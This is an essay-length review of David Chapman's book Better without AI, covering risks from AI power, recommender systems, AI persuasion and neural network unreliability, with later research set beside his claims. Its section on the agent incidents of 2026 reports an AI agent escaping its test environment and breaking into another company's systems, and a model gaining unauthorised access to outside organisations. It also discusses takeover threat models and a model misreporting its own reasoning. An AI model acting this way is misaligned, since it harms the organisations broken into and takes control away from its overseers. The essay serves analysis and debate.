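# David Chapman's Better without AI: the case against building scary AI

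## What does the book argue, and why does it fear power more than machine minds?

David Chapman's *Better without AI* (2023) is about disasters that artificial intelligence already in use, or close to it, could cause. Chapman published the full text free online in 2023, and Cloud Pattern Press released a 218-page paperback on 29 December that year. He argues that AI already does more harm than good, that it could do harm on the scale of a world war without further technical advances, and that people should shut it down unless someone finds a specific and safe way for it to do good.

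Chapman trained as an AI researcher. His doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (1990), describes Sonja, a program that uses instructions while acting on what it sees. He also has a book of the same name. In the 1980s he had shown mathematically that no feasible general method would let a robot plan for every contingency. According to Nautilus' *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can’t Dance* (2016), he came to think that all the approaches then available were unlikely to reach human-level AI. He later founded and sold a biotech informatics company, and he now writes books in instalments on the web. The main one, *Meaningness*, is about meaning, purpose and ethics.

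*Better without AI* has an introduction and five chapters. Chapman first asks which kind of AI people should fear, then describes disasters that existing systems could cause. He gives practical advice in the third chapter, argues in the fourth that rapid technological progress may not need dangerous AI, and ends with futures that people might like. The print edition also contains *Gradient Dissent*, a technical companion on the defects of neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour engineers set by adjusting many numbers until its output fits a set of examples, rather than by writing rules. Most current AI, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, works this way.

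### The case for shutting AI down

Chapman begins by arguing in the introduction that AI systems are startlingly powerful, yet nobody knows how they work, what they can do or what their wider effects will be. He expects them to weaken people's understanding of their own affairs. Governments would take drastic steps that made no sense to their own leaders, companies would follow strategies their managers did not understand, and once-respected sources of information would publish persuasive nonsense. In the book's blurb, he says this could end with people sinking into helplessness, or revolting against the machines and wrecking systems they need to survive.

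By Chapman's count, people who worry about future AI have produced a few dozen reasonably detailed and plausible scenarios in which it leads to bad outcomes, and none in which it leads to good ones. He therefore thinks people should shut AI down unless someone can find a specific path to a good outcome and gain some confidence in taking it.

That conclusion needs one more premise, since shutting AI down would also mean giving up whatever good it does. Chapman argues on *Meaningness* that promises of an AI utopia lack any specific substance, and that people can probably get the hypothetical benefits without the risks. A reader who thinks AI is the fastest way to new medicines may reject that last claim, and so could accept everything he says about ignorance and bad scenarios and still want to keep AI running.

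One reader on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a common topic, rejected Chapman's count of zero good scenarios, writing that good ones do exist. The reader added that predictions of catastrophe have a poor record and that most technologies turn out to matter less than people expected. That poor record is a weaker objection to Chapman than to people who forecast extinction, because he is talking about disasters of a size that occurred several times in the twentieth century.

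Chapman and the reader seem to want different things from a scenario. Anyone can describe a world in which AI has cured most diseases, so Chapman wants to know which system would do it, how, and what would stop it from doing something worse along the way. The reader mostly offered reasons to hope that AI will turn out to be controllable, which don't answer those questions. Still, if Chapman held his few dozen bad scenarios to the same standard, fewer would probably qualify. It is easier to write a vivid story about a disaster than about a slow improvement, and a count of stories partly measures that difference.

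### Between AI ethics and AI safety

Chapman warns of what he calls moderate apocalypses, which are worse than a disaster that kills a few million people but stop short of human extinction. The worst would be on the scale of the last century's dictatorships, genocides and world wars, according to the authorised audiobook's chapter summaries on Chartable, a podcast directory.

He thinks two existing fields have mostly neglected this range. AI ethics, as he uses the term, deals with unfair treatment of people by AI now in use, for instance when a state or company sorts people in ways that repeat old patterns of discrimination. AI safety deals with future AI that could cause human extinction. Chapman thinks people are wrong to dismiss AI ethics as minor and AI safety as far-fetched. But he claims that the dangers in between are bigger than those AI ethics deals with and more likely than those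 AI safety deals with, and that neither field has done much to propose remedies that might work.

Chapman's leading suspect is the recommender system, software that predicts which posts, videos or products a person will respond to and shows those first. He collectively calls the large technology companies that run these systems "Mooglebook". He uses the term "artificial ideology" for the political and cultural belief systems that form from what recommender systems spread.

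The ranking by likelihood is a matter of judgement. Another LessWrong reader, who broadly agreed with the book's premise, was not sure that middling disasters are more likely than very good or very bad outcomes.

The introduction has changed since the book first went online. In the version that a reader excerpted on LessWrong, Chapman treats extinction as a risk that people dismiss too easily. A later version cites the May 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading AI companies and many researchers signed it. After that, extinction was hard to call a fringe worry, and Chapman had to explain why his book was about lesser catastrophes. His answer, given in the notes to *Fluidity*, the podcast on which Matt Arnold narrates the audiobook with his permission, is that the extreme scenarios are possible in principle,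 but no one has any idea how to prevent them.

### Power instead of minds

Chapman calls AI that could cause a catastrophe "scary AI," and he spends the first chapter looking for what makes it scary. The usual stories depend on a future AI that is fundamentally different from today's, and he complains that no one can explain clearly what would make it exceptionally dangerous.

Most science fiction, and much writing on AI safety, features what Chapman calls mind-like AI, a machine with its own goals and plans that is perhaps self-aware. Chapman grants that people have a powerful intuition that intelligence requires some special mental feature, but they have no coherent account of what the feature is or what it contributes to intelligent action. According to Chartable's summary, he suggests that mental characteristics may be best treated as depending on the observer, and so as mainly irrelevant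 to risk.

Chapman treats agency, the capacity to pursue goals, similarly. He argues that the disasters in frightening AI stories still seem possible without "real" agency. Sceptics often say these stories cannot come true because a machine cannot have real goals or intentions. Arnold's notes link to a video of white blood cells that look as if they have agency. A white blood cell has no plans, but it still kills bacteria. Chapman also disagrees with people who fear AI. He objects to the human-like machines in fiction and theory because people who watch for a scheming robot may miss a system that does comparable harm in an inhuman way.

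Chapman sets aside minds and agency to focus on power. He argues that AI is dangerous when it creates large pools of power that nobody can check, and that it matters little whether a government, a company, a criminal or the AI itself uses them. According to Fluidity's episode notes, *Fear Power, Not Intelligence* (2023), superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, should scare people only insofar as it grants superpowers. The best way to prevent a catastrophe may then be to list the plausible powers and guard against the harm each could do.

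Computer security shows how this would work. In many stories of AI doom, the machine gains its power by breaking into other computers. Chapman points out that nearly all systems are now easy to break into, because hardly anyone has a strong incentive to take security seriously. Better security would take that power away from criminals, hostile states and AI systems alike, without anyone first having to settle whether a machine can want anything.

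With this approach, people can only guard the powers they have thought of, and many AI safety researchers worry that a superintelligence would find others. Chapman replies that these researchers have no good reason to expect this.

### The chimpanzee argument

They usually argue from a comparison with chimpanzees. Humans are cleverer than chimpanzees and control their future in ways chimpanzees cannot imagine, so something cleverer than humans would have unimaginable power over humans. Chapman disputes the history behind this argument in a passage that a commenter quotes in the forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. For hundreds of thousands of years, he writes, humans "were not more powerful than chimpanzees". The technologies that made the difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, which he attributes to cultural evolution, the process by which people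 copy what others know, improve it a little and pass it on. Human power jumped again with the industrial revolution, almost certainly without any rise in innate intelligence. If human power did not come from greater intelligence, a more intelligent machine would not necessarily have superpowers.

Katja Grace, who works on AI forecasting, had made much the same case in more detail in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022). She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of Bob's advantages came from the intelligence of a great many other people over a long time. Similarly, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann,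 one of the cleverest scientists alive. Grace therefore warns against expecting a machine somewhat smarter than a person to outdo a whole society.

Grace makes an exception for fields where results depend on the few most capable people. If no mathematician can solve problems of a certain difficulty, then humanity can't either, so the first AI to solve one surpasses the best mathematician and humanity as a whole at the same time.

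Chapman's history is a little too simple. Participants in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* cite the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who also credits culture with human success but argues that culture and biology advanced each other: cooking allowed smaller stomachs and bigger brains, and bigger brains could hold more culture. A letter in the review Inference describes a related idea, the cultural brain hypothesis, which predicts that animals with bigger brains should also rely more on learning from one another. So innate ability did matter, at least as a prerequisite, since chimpanzees have had as long as humans to build up a technology and have not done so.

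That correction leaves most of Chapman's point intact. A more damaging reply accepts his history but draws the opposite conclusion from it. If human power comes from accumulated culture, then the danger is an AI that adds to that culture, or accumulates its own, much faster than people do. Training a human expert takes twenty or thirty years, as one participant in the same discussion observes, while an AI could perhaps copy itself in seconds or minutes. It need not age, and it could be expert in every field at once, so it would not take decades to notice that a finding in one field matters to another. On this view, the right comparison is between human civilisation, including its computers, and a civilisation of AIs. The industrial revolution is then an awkward example for Chapman, because it shows how much power can grow when cultural accumulation speeds up, even if brains stay the same.

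Grace partly accepts this. Her best guess is that AI systems will beat humans at both using shared knowledge and coordinating, which would put them in a stronger position than a comparison of individual brains suggests. But she also lists things that might hold them back. Some knowledge is found in habits and workplaces and never reaches the internet. People may refuse to give AI systems legal rights or positions of trust. And AI systems gain little from selling their work if their owners keep the money.

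The last item is reassuring only to people who fear a machine takeover. It describes a world in which the gains from a vast amount of intellectual labour go to whoever owns the machines, which is very close to the unchecked pool of power that Chapman warns about. The chimpanzee argument is therefore weaker against superintelligence than he wants. It shows that being cleverer would not necessarily make a single machine all-powerful, but it does not settle how fast millions of machines could build up knowledge together. His broader claim about power does not depend on that speed.

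### Why he does not rely on alignment

Chapman does not share most AI safety researchers' hope in alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. He thinks nobody knows how to prevent the extreme scenarios, and he also objects to the theory. According to Arnold's summary of the chapter, writers on autonomous AI assume simplistic accounts of motivation and confuse them with accounts of ethics, and AI built on such ideas would be monstrous. The notes refer to one well-known proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, under which an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Chapman's argument about power gives a further reason for doubt, however good the theory is, because an AI that does exactly what its owner intends still leaves the owner with the power.

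One LessWrong reviewer who liked much of the book thought Chapman had dismissed alignment theory too quickly. The reviewer shared his doubts about the most elaborate extinction stories, which need an AI to improve itself at great speed, solve physics in seconds and build microscopic machines. But the reviewer considered it a convenient distortion to call alignment theory too abstract and careless of plausibility, useful for winning over readers put off by extreme pessimism. The reader who objected to the count of good scenarios also named a specific source of hope, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which conjectures that different minds tend to divide the world into the same concepts. If even a weak form of it is true, an AI might already contain something like the human concept of what people value, and engineers would have the easier job of pointing the system at it.

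That is a conjecture, and Chapman could fairly say that it isn't a plan. But his own argument has a gap. If a risk is real and nobody knows how to prevent it, one author may sensibly write about something else, but that doesn't mean research on the risk isn't worthwhile.

### The agent incidents of 2026

By 2026 companies were widely using AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and some agents had acted outside their permitted limits. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) covers two cases from that summer. An OpenAI agent got out of its testing environment and broke into another company's systems, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient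 and demanded more information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. By early December the Commission was assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

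Some of this supports Chapman's argument. The harm came through break-ins, the source of power he had singled out. Nobody needed a theory of machine minds to deal with it, since the AI Office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the use of models is monitored.

It is harder to maintain that stories about machines pursuing their own ends are a distraction. AI safety writers were using the example of an AI that escapes a test and breaks into someone else's computers long before it happened, and people who took the example seriously were better prepared for 2026 than people who watched only recommender systems. The incidents also give reason to doubt Chapman's view that it matters little who or what uses the power. It may matter little to the victim, but it matters a good deal to anyone trying to prevent the next case, because a fine can deter a company but not a program. The company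 still has to get its agents to stay within the limits it sets, which is an alignment problem as well as a security one.

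## How could recommender systems and mass persuasion cause a catastrophe?

In *Apocalypse now* (2023), Chapman sketches several of the disasters he thinks most likely, none of which requires an AI to escape, and a possible route to human extinction in the near future. Much of the danger he describes comes from recommender systems.

### From advertising to collapse

A social media company sells advertising, so it earns more when people stay longer on its site and react more to what they see. Its engineers therefore train its recommender system on records of which posts people clicked on, shared or answered. If angry people share more, the system will recommend more posts that make people angry, even if no engineer asked for that.

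People then adapt to the system. Someone who gets three replies to a careful comment and three hundred to an insult learns to write more insults, and politicians and newspapers watch the same numbers. Posts become more provocative, and the engineers retrain the system on people's reactions to them. Chapman refers readers to an interview with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, for research on this problem. Russell has argued that a system built to maximise clicks can get more of them by making people's views more extreme, as well as by pleasing them, because people with extreme views are easier to predict.

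After enough rounds, the ideas that spread best start to form artificial ideologies. Nobody designs them, and their parts need not be true or even consistent, since each part is there only because people passed it on. According to Arnold's chapter summaries, Chapman thinks these ideologies could cause social collapse if people do not confront them directly.

Recommender systems and mass persuasion could cause a collapse by weakening institutions. A court, for example, works only while most people agree on its purpose and accept even the rulings they dislike. If half the public comes to believe that the judges are secretly working for the enemy, the court's rulings no longer settle disputes. In a Goodreads review, Timon Ruban takes Chapman's argument to be that recommender systems undermine the shared myths on which the most important institutions rest. In *Who is in control of AI?* (2023),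 Chapman writes that the collapse of critical institutions seems to him "not just likely, but well under way", and that it may already be too late to shut down the systems that could destroy civilisation.

Although several readers found the collective name "Mooglebook" irritating, it makes some sense here because the mechanism does not depend on any one company's policy. A company that stopped ranking posts by engagement could lose users and advertisers to one that continued, so even an executive who understood the danger would have a reason to keep the system running.

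Chapman describes all this as a war with the machines in which people are the machines' only soldiers. A recommender system cannot vote, march or fire a gun, but people can. It coopts them in the sense that what they do, for reasons that feel like their own, ends up serving the metric its engineers set it to maximise. Flowers get bees to carry pollen in much the same way, without having any plans. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* takes a similar view of newer systems, treating them as social technologies rather than intelligent agents.

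Chapman tells readers to stop worrying about mind-like AI, but he is not always consistent. Arnold's summary of a later chapter has "unimaginably powerful evil artificial intelligences" controlling people's brains, which sounds very like mind-like AI. Chapman is presumably half joking, but a reader could easily miss that.

### The book's scenarios

A recommender system can only choose among things people have already posted. Text generators remove that limit. A company or campaign can produce a thousand versions of a claim, see which one people react to most, and train the generator to write more like it.

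In one of Chapman's detailed scenarios, as summarised by the forum reviewer who defended alignment theory, generative models tuned for engagement provoke people into political activism, and the activism leads to a world war. The reviewer considered this a mild extrapolation from what AI could already do, and easier to prevent than a machine that redesigns itself overnight.

Chapman also mentions "Sort by Controversial", a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander. Programmers in the story train a model to predict which online comments will cause the most controversy, then use it to write new ones. It produces statements that seem obviously true to some people and monstrous to others, and the programmers' company breaks up over one of them. The story illustrates how a model could turn people against each other just by accurately predicting what will divide them, without being designed to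 favor either side.

Another early reader balked at the second detailed scenario because it seemed absurd, then found that Chapman admits in the next chapter that the absurdity was deliberate. In the audiobook, that discussion appears under the title "Apocalyptic Incoherence". Chapman seems to want to catch readers using a bad test. People normally judge a story about the future by whether it makes sense, and a war fought over intelligible interests does. But if beliefs survive only because they spread, a catastrophe they cause may make no sense, even to the people taking part. A prediction in 2010 that followers of an anonymous message-board prophet would join a mob storming the US Capitol would have sounded silly too.

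This is a fair warning against dismissing a scenario because it sounds ridiculous, but it gives no reason to believe one. Most absurd stories never come true, so each step in the scenario needs its own evidence. A writer who rules out absurdity as an objection in advance also makes his scenario rather hard to criticise.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

The most direct test of the early links is *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in 2025. The researchers did not need cooperation from X, formerly Twitter, because they wrote a browser extension that intercepted each participant's feed and reordered it within about three seconds. A language model scored political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic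 practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted posts with at least four of the eight as hostile.

The researchers recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. After three days without changes, they altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, they pushed hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds. In a parallel experiment, with 529 people, they added hostile posts that matched the participants' own politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds did not change.

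Afterwards everyone rated how they felt about the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 points warmer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 points colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues say each change is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties.

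Two degrees in a hundred is a small change, but it took only a week, and about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Adding about 11 hostile posts a day also had roughly as large an effect as moving 85 further down the feed. If this result held up, it would be worrying, because a company could make people noticeably more hostile with a small change to their feeds.

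The final survey came only a day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the change lasted, and it would be a mistake to multiply three years by fifty-two weeks. Participants reported about five points more anger in surveys inside the hostile feed, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions afterwards. The estimates are also imprecise. The gain in warmth could plausibly have been anything from almost nothing to four degrees.

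A less quoted result is awkward for Chapman's first step. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones, and changing the amount of hostility had no significant effect on how much people used X or shared and liked posts. If hostility does not increase engagement, there is no particular reason for a system trained on engagement to favour hostile posts over other political posts. Piccardi and colleagues reply that such a system probably promotes hostile posts anyway, because it promotes political posts in general. Hostile posts made up a third of the political posts in participants' feeds. This mechanism is weaker than Chapman's but more hopeful, because a company could remove the hostile posts without losing much money.

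Earlier experiments had mostly found little or no effect on people's political attitudes. In 2023, researchers working with Meta reported on changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds around the 2020 US election. According to Piccardi and colleagues, neither a chronological feed nor a change in how much people saw from politically like-minded sources had a detectable effect on polarisation. Researchers who altered more than 125,000 video recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their views on policy.

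Germain Gauthier and colleagues offered a partial explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several issues, including the war in Ukraine, but those who moved the other way did not become less so. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the researchers switched it off. An experiment that removes the algorithm from people who have used it for years, as Meta's did, could easily miss this effect.

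This is the best experimental support for anything like an artificial ideology, because it shows that a ranking system's effects can last after the ranking stops. But neither switch changed how much people disliked the other party, and Chapman's route to collapse depends most on such a change.

Another limit of all these experiments is that they change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same. In Chapman's loop, politicians and journalists across a whole society change what they say because of what spreads. A person with a chronological feed still hears those politicians and reads those journalists. So the null results don't refute Chapman, but he can't cite the positive ones as measurements of the loop either.

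A rival explanation is that the loop does not need a recommender system. The blog post *signal boost autumn 2025* (2025) discusses a paper that found poisonous politics emerging without any ranking algorithm, and points out that Donald Trump's network Truth Social has a chronological feed. Connecting many people and letting each choose whom to follow may be enough to cause such politics. If so, shutting down Mooglebook's algorithms would achieve less than Chapman hopes. The same paper found that an algorithm promoting posts liked by people who usually disagree reduced polarisation, which suggests that at least some recommender systems are worth having.

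### What chatbots can persuade people to do

Unlike a feed, which chooses what people see, a chatbot can argue with them individually. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well this works in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also published in *Science*. They had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had comparatively little effect. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

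The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. They worked by filling conversations with factual claims, and more of those claims were false. This closely fits Chapman's fear of persuasive nonsense. Nobody had trained the models to lie, but accuracy fell when the researchers optimised for persuasion, much as he says the truth suffers when companies optimise for engagement.

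Someone who changes their opinion may still not join a protest. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, on 14,779 people, that tested whether AI could get people to sign a real petition or donate to charity. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed the petition by 19.7 percentage points. By June 2026, AI could beat skilled human persuaders in written conversation, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported, so a campaign no longer needed talented people for that work.

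The oddest finding is that effects on attitudes showed no sign of a correlation with effects on behaviour. This partly supports Chapman's argument and partly weakens it. AI may get people to act even when it barely changes what they believe, so critics can't take small effects on belief as proof that it is harmless. But we also can't predict political action from the large shifts in opinion. Signing a petition takes only a few seconds, whereas the world-war scenario needs people to support a cause for months and make sacrifices for it, which no ethical experiment will test.

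The same literature also gives reason for hope. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Participants' belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Someone with a motive to do so can evidently use the tools that might spread an artificial ideology to talk people out of one.

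If rival campaigns had equally good chatbots, their effects on an election result might cancel out. That would be less comforting in Chapman's scenario, because he is not worried about one side winning. Each chatbot would make its own side angrier, so the public as a whole would be angrier than before.

### Would people really go along with it?

The sharpest objections come from comments on *Moderate apocalypses* (2025), chavenet's post about the book on the discussion site MetaFilter. One commenter, klangklangston, agreed that there were good reasons to be sceptical of AI, but thought the idea of recommender systems bringing on an apocalypse took an overly online view of human behaviour. Most of life happens offline, at work and with neighbours and family, and somebody who shares furious posts all evening may still get on well with the people they are furious about.

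One could answer that swaying a minority is enough to cause a catastrophe. Wars and coups have never needed most people to take part, and politicians and journalists, who have far more influence over institutions than the average user, are also among the heaviest internet users. But this changes the argument, because the danger then depends on a small number of influential people, and we can learn little about them from average effects in a survey sample.

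The commenter's second complaint was that Chapman's account of ideology and institutions treats behaviour as determined, and that history does not support this. The experiments mostly favour the commenter. People exposed to more hostile posts became slightly colder on average, and many presumably did not change at all. Chapman can reply that a mechanism can shift a population without controlling anybody, just as a company can profit from an advertisement that nearly everyone ignores.

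Klangklangston also thought that Chapman wildly underrates how adaptable people are. I think this is the strongest objection. People have learned to live with cheap printing, radio and television, all of which helped demagogues at first. Chapman's best answer is that a recommender system can adjust to people's new habits within days, while schools, laws and customs take years to catch up. The adjustment to printing took more than a century and included some of Europe's worst religious wars, so a society can go through a moderate apocalypse before it adapts.

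The closest real example is Myanmar, where in 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. Amnesty International found that Facebook's systems had failed to stop hate speech against the Rohingya and had at times promoted it. So a recommender system can contribute to an atrocity, which some of Chapman's critics don't accept. But the army acted deliberately, and the state had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook was used there. The case is better evidence for Chapman's claim that AI puts power in dangerous hands than for the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe nobody intends.

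There is no comparable evidence for the last link, the collapse of institutions. Americans' dislike of the opposing party had been growing since about 1980, long before social media feeds existed, so the decline that Chapman sees "well under way" has other possible causes. Klangklangston complained that Chapman doesn't ask how likely his scenarios are, and the complaint is right about this link.

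### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe another catastrophe without a hostile machine in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observe that states and economies serve people partly because they need people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. As AI takes over more of this work, those who run a government or a company can neglect people with fewer consequences for themselves. Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it, since a firm that refuses to automate may go bankrupt. Humanity could eventually lose its influence over its own future permanently.

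Both arguments use competition to explain why nobody stops, and neither assumes an AI with goals of its own. Chapman's recommender systems have power only if people click, post and march, so the disaster he describes was possible with the technology of 2023. Kulveit and colleagues describe what happens when people become unnecessary, which requires AI that can do most of their work. Institutions might also run very smoothly in their scenario, whereas in Chapman's they stop functioning.

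The first process could speed up the second, because a public that no longer trusts its courts, newspapers or civil servants may be glad to hand their work to a machine that seems impartial. Human adaptability, the best objection to Chapman, would then offer less protection. People have usually forced institutions to change by voting, striking or refusing to fight, and the last two work only while somebody needs their labour.

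## Can neural networks be made safe, and does scientific progress need them?

Both of these catastrophes depend on people handing more work to AI. In *Gradient Dissent*, Chapman argues that the technology isn't fit for most of that work, even if the companies behind it behave well. According to Arnold's episode notes, Chapman considers neural networks expensive, poorly understood, deceptive and "unfixably unreliable". He wants governments to regulate them, users to avoid them, and engineers to eventually replace them with something better.

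Most new technologies are unreliable at first, and engineers improve them. Chapman's case for replacing neural networks therefore depends on his claim that they are "unfixably" unreliable. If engineers can fix the faults, users only need to be careful until that happens.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The title is a pun on gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all neural networks. An engineer feeds the network an example, such as a photograph labelled "cat", and measures how wrong its output is. A calculation called backpropagation then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each of the network's millions or billions of adjustable numbers would reduce the error. The training program shifts each number a little in that direction and goes on to the next example. The procedure includes no description of what a cat is. Any pattern that separates the cat photographs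 from the rest will reduce the error, including patterns that no person would use.

In *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2019), which Chapman cites, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks recognize objects by shape or by texture. They used software that repaints one picture in the texture of another to make images with two possible answers, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed these to people and to networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people went by shape 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so only 22% of the time. Ordinary photographs hide this difference because an animal shaped like a cat nearly always has a cat's fur too.

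Networks can also rely on patterns that people can't see. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), also on Chapman's list, describes networks that still gave confident and correct answers after researchers had blanked out 95% of an image's pixels, leaving nothing a person could recognise. The remaining pixels did predict the label in that collection of images, but there is little reason to expect them to do so elsewhere. Small changes to an image can also make a network fail when it had seemed to work. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Computers Are Getting Much Better at Image Recognition*, Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss moved every pixel in some pictures slightly to one side, and a network no longer recognised the otters and airplanes in them.

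In medicine the same fault could kill someone. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The records showed this because doctors had sent the asthmatics straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

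Chapman's own example counts against "unfixably", though. Geirhos and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer identified the object. The retrained network relied on shape 81% of the time and was also more accurate on noisy and distorted pictures. Another paper on Chapman's list, *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), reports 87% for a much larger network.

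Chapman could reply that the researchers removed this shortcut only because they had found it, and that nobody knows how many others remain. That is a good reason not to use a network for decisions where a rare mistake would do great harm. But it supports only the claim that nobody can show the faults are gone, which is weaker than his.

### Can mathematics be cunning?

Anonymous Function, a commenter on chavenet's MetaFilter post, complained that Chapman ascribes "deceptive cunning" to the mathematics that trains image classifiers. This complaint about wording is fair, especially since Chapman spends his first chapter telling readers not to look for minds in machines. The commenter also suspected that Chapman was angry because neural networks had beaten the methods of his youth, but that doesn't bear on whether he is right.

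Still, "deceptive" can describe an effect on people rather than an intention. For example, an engineer sees a high test score and wrongly concludes that the network recognises cats by their shape. Training contributes to this error because it favours anything that raises the score, including shortcuts. *The Future of Everything is Lies, I Guess* (aphyr, 2026) uses "lie" in a similar sense for chatbots, which, like books and bicycle computers, have no intentions but can leave people believing something false.

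The case is stronger for chatbots than for image classifiers. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the answers, and a rater who can't check an answer may reward one that merely sounds right, so training can make mistakes more convincing. The word "cunning" is harder to defend because it suggests a plan.

### Studying text generators, and replacing them

Chapman calls text generators "genre imitation engines, not knowledge bases" (quoted in The Browser's *Text Ghost*). A chatbot asked for a legal brief will imitate the form of one, including citations, whether or not the cited cases exist. Chapman thinks larger models have improved mostly because they happen to store more facts, though they store them unreliably.

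Chapman's first proposal is to study how these systems work. Most research treats a network as a black box and measures how its scores change with more data or a different design. Chapman wants to know what steps a trained network carries out when it runs, described in terms relevant to the user's task. For example, an engineer who knew that a classifier relied on texture could predict that it would misclassify a leopard-print sofa. He also thinks that holding AI developers to the norms of other engineers would make their products considerably safer.

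The second proposal is to separate language from knowledge. A fairly small system would write fluent text and look up its facts in a database of text written by people. Someone could then trace a false statement to its source and correct it, which is hard to do when a fact is spread across billions of numbers in a neural network.

Two of the papers he cites suggest that this is technically plausible. In *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained networks with fewer than ten million adjustable numbers to write fluent short stories using a small child's vocabulary. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), from a DeepMind team, reported that a model with a twenty-fifth as many adjustable numbers as GPT-3, but with access to a huge text database, performed about as well on a standard test of predicting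 text.

Companies adopted half of the idea. Chatbots now routinely search the web, but a very large neural network still processes the results, and it can misreport a page it has just retrieved. Writing a simple children's story also takes much less knowledge than answering a medical question, and it isn't clear that language and knowledge can be separated so neatly in harder tasks. For example, a system needs some knowledge of drugs to interpret a question about drug interactions.

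Chapman asks whether better text generators would be good or bad. That is the right question for someone who fears power, because a cheap and accurate generator would be more useful to both propagandists and doctors.

### Reliability in 2025 and 2026

Some of the unreliability came from how companies scored their models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues pointed out that most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores best by guessing. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on a set of factual questions. They answered 22% and 24% correctly, but the first declined to answer about half the questions and got 26% wrong, while the second hardly ever declined and got 75% wrong. A company can therefore cut errors by two-thirds without replacing neural networks, although a model that gets a quarter of such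 questions wrong is still a poor source of facts.

Researchers also began to get the kind of understanding Chapman had asked for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which it had not used. The researchers' tracing method produced a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

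People still disagree about whether anyone understands these systems. kripken (2026) discusses a paper in which Olivia Guest and two colleagues argue that the supposed mystery is mysticism, since people designed the networks and know what function they are meant to approximate. kripken accepts that people know a lot, but asks whether they know enough. They don't for Chapman's purposes, because a hospital may know every number in its pneumonia model and still not know that the model treats asthma as a sign of lower risk.

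By 2026 AI agents could work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the technology is unfit for most purposes. Yet aphyr, writing early that year, still encountered falsehoods from chatbots nearly every day. These observations can both be true because the harm from an error depends on how easily someone can catch it. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but a patient who gets wrong advice may find out too late. Chapman's warning is strongest where checking is slow or expensive. The difficulty of checking also helps explain what AI has and has not done for science.

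### The case for science without AI

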